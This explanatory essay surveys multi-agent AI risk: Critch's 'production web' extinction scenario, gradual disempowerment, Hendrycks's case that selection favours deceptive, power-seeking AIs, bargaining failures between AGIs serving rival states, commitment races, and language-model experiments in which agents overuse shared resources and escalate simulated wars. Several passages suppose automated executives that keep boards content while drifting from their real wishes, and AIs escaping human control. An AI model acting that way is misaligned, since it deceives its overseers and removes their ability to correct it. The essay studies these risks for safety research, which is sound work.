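Critch defines a robust agent-agnostic process as a pattern in a group that tends to reach the same result no matter which members carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times and the group will still arrive.

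Critch thinks that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company may achieve little if another takes its place, so it may be easier to change the conditions that all of them work under. Similarly, it can be easier to persuade a whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave the group.

A robust process usually has a control loop that corrects any departure from its course, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. In a market, competition can act as the control loop, because a firm that automates too slowly loses business to faster ones. Critch counts the race between developers to cut safety as another example. Robust processes can also be good, and he supports a proposal for a market in which organisations compete to regulate AI better.

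### The production web

Critch's main story begins with a useful product and ends with human extinction:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Competing companies turn it into software that can manage staff, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work.
2. Companies that let the software make decisions act faster and negotiate better deals. Others have to copy them or fall behind.
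3. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all of their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
4. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies harm consumers.
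5. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs.
6. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

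Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, the software replaces engineers first and managers later. In another, banks automate instead of losing their business, and regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but that would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

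Critch uses these variants to argue that the order of events hardly matters. If a law protected managers' jobs, or if banks kept up with the companies, competition would still reward whoever automated the next task. The variants illustrate this claim but are not evidence for it, because Critch chose all the endings himself. They also assume that firms quickly adopt the most efficient methods. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and some customers prefer to deal with people. Such delays would give governments more time to act, though they would not break the control loop.

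The stories in the second part of the post unfold faster. In the "flash war", two countries use automatic monitoring to deter each other, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone, whether machines or people decide to retaliate. In the other story, an economy slips out of human control in little more than a year. A company releases software for automated organisations that find business deals, arrange them by email and take a share of the profits in a new digital currency. Five such organisations exist after a month and dozens after two. By the fifth month they have deals with almost every major company, and they later win people over with free houses, food and favourable news. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory produces five others a day until its resources run out. With enough materials, one factory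 would become 60 million in ten days.

Critch takes no position on how fast events like these could happen in reality. The faster they happen, the less time people have to organise. In this story, people also have little desire to organise, because everyone seems to be getting richer.

### Critch and Christiano on the shareholders

Paul Christiano, who coined the term "strategy-stealing assumption", asked exactly how the companies would be using their resources against their shareholders' interests. Competition may force an aligned firm to automate, trade with other automated firms and reinvest most of its profits, but it does not determine what the firm eventually does with the proceeds. Shareholders need air and water, so an aligned firm would work as hard to protect these as it does to secure its electricity. It would also warn its board about the likely outcome, since that would be a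 disaster for the firm's own goals too.

Christiano also argued that looking after people costs too little to decide who wins. Suppose one group reinvests 95 per cent of its income and spends the rest on its members' lives, while everyone else reinvests 99 per cent. If wealth grows in proportion to reinvestment, the group's share of the world's wealth falls by only about 30 per cent while the economy grows 10,000-fold. Christiano's own rough estimate was a fall of half. He pointed out that taxes and wars usually redistribute wealth much faster than this.

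In Critch's scenario, each company's automated chief executive at first meets its board regularly so that the board can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to hold fewer of them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but they cannot reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law.

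Suppose two companies start out the same size, and board meetings reduce one company's growth from 25 to 20 per cent a year. After ten years, the company without meetings is about 50 per cent larger. Few boards would accept that difference, even though it might build up too slowly to ever look like an emergency.

Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. If each decision preserved 99.99 per cent of what people care about, almost nothing would remain after a million decisions, assuming that the losses multiply and nobody repairs them. Regular board meetings would be one way to repair the losses, so it matters a great deal whether competition forces boards to give up those meetings.

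#### A dispute about words or facts?

Christiano and Critch disagree partly about the word "aligned". Christiano called the automated chief executive misaligned because it keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want. Critch would have described the companies as "imperfectly aligned" but was willing to call them misaligned. If alignment means trying to do what one's principal intends, Christiano is right about the original story, in which the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training. A system that knows its actions will kill its owners, and continues because they have stopped checking, is not trying to do what they intend.

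Critch also described a version in which every AI is aligned with its own users. Two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. Inside A, a group that cares only about efficiency gains influence with the help of AI that serves it faithfully. A's economy grows faster, so B feels threatened and lets a similar group develop. Eventually these groups overwhelm the cultures they came from. In this version, the people the AI serves are the ones who do not care enough about human survival.

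Christiano asked why such a group would outcompete people who also invest for the future but care about human lives. He also doubted that efficiency-minded groups in rival countries would help each other. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese firms would lose ground to one that sold them. Critch replied that automated firms would be better at making deals, so two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. That is plausible, but a firm that serves human shareholders could make the same deal, so Critch's reply does not show that indifference to people is an advantage.

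The two therefore disagree about facts as well as words. Christiano thinks that firms gain very little by neglecting people unless alignment proves difficult. Critch thinks that small advantages add up and that agreements are hard to reach. Partly as a result, Christiano favours work on aligning individual systems, while Critch wants more new researchers to study bargaining and cooperation. The production web requires both imperfect alignment and a failure to agree, so a large enough improvement in either alignment or cooperation could prevent it.

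#### Critch's own estimate

In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Critch put the chance of human extinction from the interaction of several AI systems at about 50 per cent. He expected any such extinction to come some years after developers had individually safe AGI systems, meaning ones that obeyed their creators and users. He put the chance of extinction from a single out-of-control AI at 15 to 25 per cent.

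These are personal judgements. The 50 per cent covers more than competition, because Critch expected people to die from some combination of pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict. He put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at about 20 per cent, or below 10 per cent without a major international effort to regulate AI.

### Selection among AIs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks gives a more general reason to expect the spread of AIs that neglect people. He argues that AI systems meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection because they vary, new versions inherit features from old ones, and some versions spread more than others. He expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour AIs that replace people, deceive others and gain power.

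Even a modest advantage can make ruthless systems the majority. Suppose that 1 per cent of the AI systems in use are ruthless, and that in each round of copying a ruthless system produces 11 copies for every ten that an ordinary one produces. Ruthless systems would outnumber ordinary ones after 49 rounds, which would take about four years if firms replaced their systems every month, or 12 years if they did so every quarter.

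However, people do much of the selecting, and they can select for traits they like, as they did when breeding dogs from wolves. A company can refuse to buy a deceptive AI if it can recognise one. Hendrycks's argument is therefore more convincing for traits that buyers cannot see, or that help the buyer at someone else's expense. He suggests giving AI agents better motives, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

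### Gradual disempowerment

A catastrophe could also build from many smaller harms, as the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her scenario as a combination of manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. These harms slowly weaken society's main systems until they set off a chain of events ending in irreversible collapse. Competition plays a smaller part than in the production web, since several of these harms can come from deliberate misuse.

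Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the reasons why large social systems serve people at all. People influence these systems through explicit choices, such as how they vote and what they buy. They also have implicit influence, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. AI could weaken both kinds of influence in three areas:

- **The economy.** AI takes over more work and more business decisions. Firms then need people less as workers, and also as customers, because fewer people have wages to spend.
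- **The state.** A government that can tax AI companies and automate its police and army depends less on the support of its citizens. People may keep the right to vote, but officials have less to fear from ignoring them.
- **Culture.** AI produces more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their psychological weaknesses. The ideas that spread most easily may no longer be the ones that help people.

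People's loss of influence in one area can cause them to lose it in another. For example, companies that need few workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and those laws can make the companies richer. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could eventually lose so much influence that they could not secure even their own survival. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours says in its article *Gradual disempowerment* that this could happen even if developers prevent AI systems from seeking power.

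Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Some of their governments answer less to citizens because they do not need their taxes. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, shows that this is not inevitable. But oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, and a fully automated state would not.

This account suggests another answer to Christiano's question about shareholders. People own shares only as long as courts and police uphold their ownership. If a state no longer needed its citizens, it could take their shares, and an aligned firm might be unable to stop it. But if the state's AI were aligned, it would still serve somebody. The result might be permanent rule by a few people, which could be an existential catastrophe even though those people would still be in control.

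#### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. Their scenarios describe a society that moves towards catastrophe with little opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, as they have during earlier technological changes. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology* of an invention opening a door that people can choose whether to go through.

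Jedlička also argues that people react to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. A rumour that a financially sound bank is about to fail can cause a run that makes it fail. In the same way, expectations about advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

The events of 2026 give his criticism some support. Employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow development, and members of the US Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that resistance will become harder as AI advances. A strike works because an employer needs its workers, and mass protests work partly because soldiers may refuse to fire on them. Automation removes both kinds of leverage, so people have the best chance of changing course while the economy and the state still depend on them.

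Jedlička expects developments to branch, reverse or change suddenly, which makes a smooth decline less likely. He does not claim that conflict would make people safe. Violent resistance, or a harsh response to it, could also do great damage.

### Many limited agents

Systems could also become dangerous in combination even if none of them is an AGI. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Tomašev and colleagues suggest that general intelligence may first appear in a group of lesser agents with complementary skills, which they call a "patchwork AGI". One agent might find information, another write code and a third manage money. Safety tests on each agent alone could miss what the group can do. The paper proposes running such agents in controlled markets with audits, reputations and human oversight.

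*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* traces similar problems to the way developers train AI. They usually train a system as if the world will not react to it. Once the system is in use, people, institutions and other AIs adapt to it, so the patterns it learned may stop holding. The more aggressively it exploits those patterns, the more reason others have to change their behaviour.

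In the paper's opening example, set in San Francisco in 2027, competing AI systems try to secure seats for their own customers by making restaurant reservations that nobody will use. Suppose a restaurant has 100 seats and three booking systems each have 30 customers. If each system books 30 seats, everyone can eat. If each tries to book 60 to keep its options open, the first gets 60, the second gets the remaining 40, and the third gets none. The restaurant turns away 30 people and has 40 empty seats.

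There are real examples of harm from systems that work as designed. The paper cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating with one another. The high prices benefit the firms that use the algorithms and hurt only their customers. In the restaurant example, however, the systems fail the people they are meant to serve. The production web is an extreme case of this second kind of failure, because its shareholders die too. Price collusion is therefore only weak evidence for the production web.

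#### Competition as a cure

Competition may not eliminate uncooperative systems, despite the objection that users will abandon them and regulators will reject them. According to the paper, competition encourages cooperation only when the parties deal with each other repeatedly, know whom they are dealing with, and can punish bad behaviour before it does too much damage. AI agents often act through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or put them behind a new company name. This weakens all three conditions, although identity checks and public records of agents' behaviour could restore some of them.

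The paper also considers the objection that current AI has caused no catastrophic coordination failure. It replies that by the time such a failure is undeniable, society may depend too heavily on the technology to change course easily. This is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it is not evidence that competition between aligned systems could kill everyone. The real cases so far have been far less severe.

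### Seeing the trend and stopping it

If AI systems do what their principals intend, people can ask them what is likely to happen and get an honest answer. A company's AI would warn its board that the oxygen was running out, a newspaper's AI would report it, and a government's AI would help draft a law to prevent it. Because these systems would have different goals, they would have little reason to help one another hide the problem.

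Carl Shulman, one of the researchers behind the 2013 race model, argued to Critch in 2021 that a few governments control much of the world's economy and have power over the companies inside their borders. They already regulate companies, and even invade small countries, for much weaker reasons than the imminent death of their own leaders. Shulman argued that with honest advisers, these governments would see the danger and could slow down while staying ahead of smaller powers. He thought the US and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but probably would not.

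The main answer to this argument is that people can see a danger and still be unable to act together to prevent it. Suppose ten firms each gain 10 by automating without limits, and each firm that does so costs every firm 3, including itself. A firm then makes a net gain of 7 by automating, whatever the others do, but if all ten automate, each loses 20 overall. Even if an honest adviser explained all of this to every firm, each would still do better by automating.

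Suppose two governments each control five of the firms. If one government lets its firms automate, they gain 50 in total but do 75 worth of damage to one another, so that government does better by stopping them even if the other does not stop its own. Shulman's argument is therefore much stronger for a few large powers than for many independent firms. It would fail in this example if a government valued getting ahead of its rival at more than 25. Shulman acknowledged that it would also weaken if AI allowed small firms and countries to match the superpowers.

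Gradual change is harder to stop than a sudden threat. Shulman compared the problem to avoiding nuclear war, where leaders know which act would lead to disaster. In the production web, no single act would. Each new step in automation brings real benefits and does only a small part of the harm, so even a government with perfect information could reasonably put off the costly decision to stop for another year. In Critch's version with two cultures, the efficiency-minded groups' advantage at each stage is too small to alarm regulators.

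Kulveit and colleagues add that people may also lose their means of acting together. Firms and countries that limit their use of AI risk falling behind those that do not. People would normally turn to the state to solve that problem, but by then the state may depend less on voters and more on AI companies. Honest advice to officials would help only if they still had reason to protect everyone else.

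Besides giving warnings, aligned systems might propose agreements that people have not thought of, or check whether each side is keeping its promises. But an AI can be honest and obedient without being good at negotiation, and firms may not ask it for help until the problem is serious.

On balance, the argument from competition alone is weakest if a few governments control advanced AI and still depend on their citizens. It is stronger if many firms and states have such systems and automation has already made most people unnecessary. When someone asked Critch in 2023 how humanity could avoid the outcome he feared, he said he had no success story. His best guess was a worldwide framework for regulating computing power that would leave people free to think and use AI but unable to destroy civilisation.

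## How AGIs acting for rivals could come to conflict

Aligned AGIs could also do great harm by fighting on behalf of their principals. If two governments claim the same territory, an AGI that faithfully serves one will work against an AGI that faithfully serves the other. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide failures among AI agents into three types:

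- **Miscoordination** happens when agents want the same outcome and still fail to bring it about, like two drivers who swerve into each other while trying to avoid a crash.
- **Conflict** happens when agents' goals differ but partly overlap, and they end up with a result that they could have improved for some of them without making it worse for any. It includes wars, lawsuits and overfishing.
- **Collusion** happens when agents cooperate although people want them to compete. After German petrol stations widely adopted adaptive pricing software in 2017, for instance, the software raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors.

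Miscoordination should become rarer as AI improves. Agents that share a goal have no reason to lie to each other, so one can announce its plan and the others can follow. Conflict may not become rarer, because agents with different goals can use their greater abilities against each other.

### Why rational rivals should settle

War destroys things that both sides value, so they should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states sometimes fail to find one.

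Suppose states A and B, each advised by its own AGI, dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning the whole prize, and each side suffers losses worth 10 whoever wins. On average, war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A therefore prefers a settlement to war if it gets more than 50, and B does if it keeps more than 30, which leaves less than 70 for A. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

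In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *a* and *b* are the two sides' costs as shares of the prize, this bargaining range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. If A is stronger, it can demand more, but the range still exists. The range is wider if the two sides dislike risk, because they then prefer a certain 60 to a gamble worth 60 on average.

Fearon leaves out wars started by irrational leaders, and by leaders who benefit from war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. An obedient AGI could serve either kind of leader, so these wars may matter as much for AGI as the ones he explains. But even rational leaders who would suffer from a war themselves can fail to agree on a deal that avoids it, for the reasons below.

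### Secrets

Suppose A's AGI has found a flaw in the software that runs B's air defences. A now thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and will not accept less than 70. B knows nothing about the flaw, thinks each side has an even chance, and will not accept less than 40. Together they demand 110, so no split of 100 satisfies both. This happens whenever the sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100 per cent plus their combined losses from war, which are 20 per cent of the prize here.

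A cannot solve the problem by telling B about the flaw, because B would fix it. If A merely claims to have a secret advantage, B has no reason to believe it, since a weak state would make the same claim to get a better deal. According to Fearon, Japan faced this difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. Japan's leaders knew more than the Russians about how good the Japanese army was and about Russian weaknesses in the region. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced its advantage, and revealing its plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to succeed.

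Secrets can also lead a state to fight for its reputation. If its rivals don't know how much it would endure, it may choose a damaging war over a concession that would invite further demands. Fearon gives the example of small nations that fight losing wars to show they are hard to subdue. An AGI that deals with many rivals could have the same motive.

AGIs might be better than people at estimating the odds from the same evidence, and they could consider far more possible settlements. They could also share secrets more safely. Hammond and colleagues note that an AI system could commit to erasing private information, while a person cannot choose to forget. A could show the flaw to a neutral AI that told B only A's true odds of winning and then deleted the rest. But B would still learn from the odds that it had a weakness, and would start looking for it.

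### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides that know everything relevant can still go to war if neither can trust the other to keep an agreement. No court or police force can make powerful states honour their promises.

One case is a large advantage from striking first. Suppose A's chance of winning is 75 per cent if it attacks first, 60 per cent if both attack together, and 45 per cent if B attacks first. A can get 75 − 10 = 65 from a surprise attack and B can get 55 − 10 = 45, so together they again demand 110. A 60–40 split would be better for both than a war in which they attack together, but each would do better still by agreeing to the split and then attacking without warning. Repeated dealings do not help here as they do in trade, because the victim may not survive to retaliate.

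Fearon doubts that this problem alone causes many wars. European leaders in July 1914 apparently believed that striking first gave a great advantage, but they had been at peace until then with the same weapons. Fearon thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the bargaining range, so smaller misjudgements can cause a war. If attack turns out to be easier than defence, a cyberattack that shut down a rival's data centres might give a larger advantage than striking first gave any army in 1914.

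#### A rival about to pull ahead

A shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose 10 of the prize of 100 is available this year and the other 90 only later. A has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war today, but its AGI is improving so fast that its chance will be 90 per cent next year. Each side would still lose 10 by fighting.

War this year is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to B. If B waits, the most A can give it this year is 10. Next year a war over the remaining 90 would be worth 9 − 10 = −1 to B, so A could demand all 90 and B would have to agree. Waiting is therefore worth at most 10 to B, so it attacks now.

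A lasting 60–40 split in B's favour would have been better for both than a war this year, which gives A only 30 on average. But A cannot bind itself to honour that split once it is stronger. This reasoning works even if B expects A to use its new strength only to bargain harder, not to attack.

Fearon considers such preventive motives more common than fear of a surprise attack. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Changes in relative strength that once took decades could take months during a takeoff, so a declining state would have little time to find guarantees.

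Concessions can make the problem worse if they change the balance of power. Fearon mentions disputes over strategically important territory, and computing power might be similar for AGI. If A avoids conflict by giving B some of its data centres, B can run more copies of its AGI and may demand more later.

### Stakes that cannot be divided

Two governments might each insist that their own AGI have final authority over all the others. Final authority can't be divided, so there may be no settlement that both governments prefer to conflict. Fearon's example of an indivisible issue is a dispute over which prince should sit on the Spanish throne.

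He finds this explanation less convincing, because states can usually pay each other, trade concessions on other matters or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. In the original example, a lottery that gave A the prize 60 per cent of the time would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 10 more than each would get from a war.

After the draw, however, either side would want to break the agreement if it lost, because the loser gets nothing, while fighting would still be worth 50 to A or 30 to B. Indivisible stakes are therefore dangerous mainly when nobody can enforce the result. If the winner gained permanent control of the most powerful AGI, it could also refuse to pay any compensation it had promised.

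### Wars that nobody should want

In all these examples, war does each side much less damage than the prize is worth. If the damage to each side exceeded the value of the whole prize, each would rather surrender everything than fight, and neither secrets nor broken promises would make war rational. Most principals would consider a war that killed everyone worse than surrendering everything. Fearon's argument therefore explains limited wars between AGI-armed rivals better than it explains extinction.

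Such a war could still happen if a leader expected a first strike to prevent retaliation, did not care about the deaths, or misjudged how far the fighting would spread. It could also happen if a side had committed in advance to fight regardless of the consequences. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads. At best, Fearon's theory identifies situations in which AGIs acting for rivals would be at risk of fighting.

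### Agents that read each other's code

Software may allow commitments that states cannot make, because one program can read another and work out what it will do, while a government's intentions are hidden. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a way to use this, which he called program equilibrium. Each principal submits a program to play a game on its behalf, and each program reads the other's code before choosing its move.

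In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while its victim gets 1. Suppose principals A and B submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so they cooperate and each side gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets 2 at most. Neither principal can gain by changing its program alone, so mutual cooperation is now a Nash equilibrium, unlike in the ordinary game.

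This solution is fragile, because even an extra blank space makes two programs differ, and rival developers are very unlikely to write identical code. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that search for a mathematical proof of what the other program will do, even if its code is very different from their own.

One program studied by Critch and colleagues defects unless it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate. When two copies meet, both find a proof and cooperate if the maximum length is large enough. This is surprising because each copy is looking for proof that the other will find a proof about it, and so on without end, so both searches seem bound to fail. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics, about 95 per cent expected the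 searches to fail.

The programs cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a system of logic can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X. Here, X is the statement that both programs cooperate. The code shows that a short enough proof of X would lead both programs to cooperate, which would make X true. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then guarantees that such a proof exists, so each program finds it and cooperates.

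The opposite design cooperates unless it finds proof that the other program will defect. By the same reasoning, two copies of it defect against each other, even though the design sounds friendlier, because a proof that they will defect would make them defect. It can also be easy to exploit. If it can only read proofs of up to ten characters, it will cooperate even with a program that always defects, since the proof of that defection is longer. The more suspicious design never cooperates with a program that is going to defect.

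#### What would stop AGIs from doing this

If A's AGI could prove that it would keep to the 60–40 split after pulling ahead, B would have no reason to start a preventive war. But there are several obstacles to using such proofs between real AGIs:

- **Length.** The simplest search tries every possible string of characters, which takes exponentially longer as proofs get longer. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a better search would let two such programs cooperate on an ordinary computer, but they leave this as an open problem.
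- **Readability.** Their programs are a few lines long. A neural network consists of billions of learned numbers, and nobody can yet prove much about how a large one will behave. A program that cooperates only after finding a proof would defect against it.
- **Authenticity.** B has to know that A is running the code it has shown, and that A has no second AGI with different instructions.
- **Secrecy.** Code that lets a rival check A's intentions may also reveal its methods and weaknesses.

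The programs can cooperate without being certain what the other will do. In a version with some randomness, each program cooperates 95 per cent of the time once it can prove that the other will cooperate at least that often. Both then cooperate at the same time in at least 90 per cent of cases.

I think the hardest obstacle is that A's principal could replace the AGI next year. A principal with the power to correct its AGI or switch it off can also break the AGI's promises. Giving up that power would make the promises more credible, but it would leave the principal unable to fix a mistake, which is a serious drawback when the principal is unsure that its AGI is aligned.

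#### Agents that think alike

AGIs that cannot read each other's code might still cooperate if they are very similar. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate, because the other will probably make the same choice. Suppose the two choices match with probability *q*. With the payoffs above, an agent that cooperates expects 3*q* + (1 − *q*), and one that defects expects 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*). Cooperation is better if *q* is above 75 per cent.

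Others reject this reasoning because one agent's choice does not cause the other's, and each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does. If AGIs did accept the reasoning, the similarity between models that makes their failures coincide would also have a benefit. But the benefit would apply only to AGIs that saw their situations as alike. An AGI whose principal is about to fall behind faces a different choice from one whose principal is about to take the lead.

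### Commitment races

An agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other now has to swerve. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that AGIs could end up racing to make such commitments. In his account, agents that judge every action purely by its expected consequences will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will usually give in to credible threats themselves, however unfair.

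The original example, with its prize of 100, shows how strong the temptation to commit early can be. Suppose A and B will settle on 60–40 if both wait. Before they talk, A could commit to fighting unless it gets 69, and B could commit to fighting unless it gets 49. If only one commits, the other gets slightly more by giving in than by fighting. If both do, their demands add up to 118, so they go to war.

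| | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 60, 40 | 51, 49 |
| **A commits** | 69, 31 | 50, 30 |

Each side gains 9 by committing if the other waits, and loses 1 if the other has committed too. Committing is therefore worthwhile unless a side is more than 90 per cent sure that the other has already committed. The game has two peaceful equilibria, in which one side commits and the other gives in, and each side prefers the one in which it commits. In the third, each side commits with 90 per cent probability, so they go to war 81 per cent of the time.

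War happens here only when each side commits without knowing what the other has done. If B saw A's commitment before making its own, B would give in. A more destructive war would make giving in more attractive, but it would also widen the bargaining range and let whoever committed first demand more.

#### Honest disagreements about fairness

Even AGIs that want only a fair deal could end up in conflict because of their own commitments. Kokotajlo imagines two that commit early to punishing bullies but use different rules to decide what counts as bullying. Suppose A and B have to divide 100 units of computing power, and neither gets any without a deal. A could use all 100, but B could use no more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution picks the split with the largest product of the two gains, which is 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could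 get. Here that fraction is two-thirds, so A gets about 67 and B about 33.

If A follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B follows the Nash rule, A insists on 67 and B on 50. Each treats the other's demand as unfair and has committed to punishing it. If they had compared rules before committing, they could easily have settled on something in between.

#### Would AGIs be so foolish?

Kokotajlo argues that even a highly intelligent AGI might not foresee this, because the pressure to commit first pushes it to decide before it has thought enough. At that moment it may be less wise than people are now. Brutal threats are fairly rare among people, but he argues that this may not hold for AGIs, because people can seldom bind themselves for life, while an AGI might do so by changing its own code. Some AGIs may also be hard to retaliate against. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem,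 and he regards disaster as a possibility serious enough to study, though not the default outcome.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligence could avoid another's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other. Its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument within days. The post now claims only that its method could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. That would still be useful in the example above, where demands of 118 exceed the prize by only 18.

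Hammond and colleagues suggest designing agents that can renegotiate their commitments when circumstances change, and limiting the kinds of commitments agents may make. A commitment that an agent can revise is safer but less useful as a threat. An AGI would be at a disadvantage if its rivals did not accept the same limits, so the limits would need enforcement.

### Conflict without time to intervene

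A threat is most credible if nobody can call it off, which gives principals a reason to take people out of the decision. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to deter an attack by guaranteeing nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were incapacitated. But taking people out of the decision also leaves little chance to stop a retaliation launched by mistake.

Human supervision does not ensure control either. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted the system.

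Competition can also speed up decisions until people can't follow them. In the flash crash of 2010, the American stock market lost about 1 trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Researchers later concluded that high-speed trading programs did not start the crash but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances. Exchanges could halt trading because they had authority over everyone who traded on them. No one has such authority over the AGIs of rival states, so the states would have to agree on a way to pause them before a crisis began.

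Rules may also fall behind AGIs over longer periods. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* points out that developers can change an AI system's behaviour in days, while similar changes take months in organisations and can take years in law. An agreement written for one generation of AGIs might fit the next one badly.

Speed also has advantages. AGIs could exchange thousands of proposals in the time human diplomats take to travel to a meeting. They might also be less prone to panic or to misreading an enemy's intentions. The effect of speed on the risk of war depends on whether principals use it to negotiate or to strike before the other side can react.

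### Experiments with language models

No AGIs exist, so researchers have tested language models in simple games and simulated crises. Most of the experiments that Hammond and colleagues describe date from 2024 or earlier and used models far weaker than those of 2026.

#### Shared resources

In GovSim, a test published by Piatti and colleagues in 2024, groups of AI agents share a resource and decide how much to use. The agents fish in a lake, graze animals on common pasture, or run factories that pollute. A group fails if it uses so much that the resource collapses. For example, suppose a lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish, the most it can hold, and the fish left after each month's catch double in number, up to that limit. Five fishers can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, which grow to 50, and the fishers empty the lake when they try to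 take 15 tonnes each again.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and even the most advanced sustained a shared resource in only 54 per cent of cases. Hammond and colleagues relate this to earlier work on similar games, in which one agent's overuse often led others to take more. The result suggests that a model can discuss cooperation fluently and still fail to cooperate. It is weak evidence about later models, which may plan further ahead.

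#### Military crises

Rivera and colleagues (2024) had AI agents run eight imaginary countries and recorded whether they moved towards peace or war. All five models tested escalated in some way, even when peaceful options were available. Arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions. Hammond and colleagues cite other studies in which language models in military simulations often responded more aggressively than people did, and made inconsistent decisions in crises.

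These results are a good reason not to let such models command weapons, but they are weaker evidence of how an AGI that serves a government faithfully would act. A model in a war game may write what usually happens in stories about war, and it loses nothing if an imaginary city is destroyed. A faithful AGI would have to weigh losses that the government cared about.

#### Incompatible habits

To study miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to move right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. Another model described each traffic scene to them. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for copies without this training.

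Each copy did what it was trained to do, and both wanted the ambulance to get through. AGIs trained separately in rival countries could clash in the same way over less visible habits, such as which movements of troops or software they treat as a threat. But the drivers had to act without first agreeing on a rule, and AGIs that could talk beforehand should avoid most failures of this kind. Fearon likewise thinks it far-fetched that a handful of states would go to war if coordination were their only problem.

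#### What the games leave out

Small changes to an experiment can make models more or less cooperative. In one simple negotiation game, repeated play and self-criticism made models bargain more aggressively. In another study, assigning roles to the agents was enough to produce coercion or manipulation. Models also differed widely in how readily they cooperated when researchers simulated selection among agents over time. A single rate of cooperation for "AI" would therefore mean little, and it couldn't simply be extrapolated to AGI.

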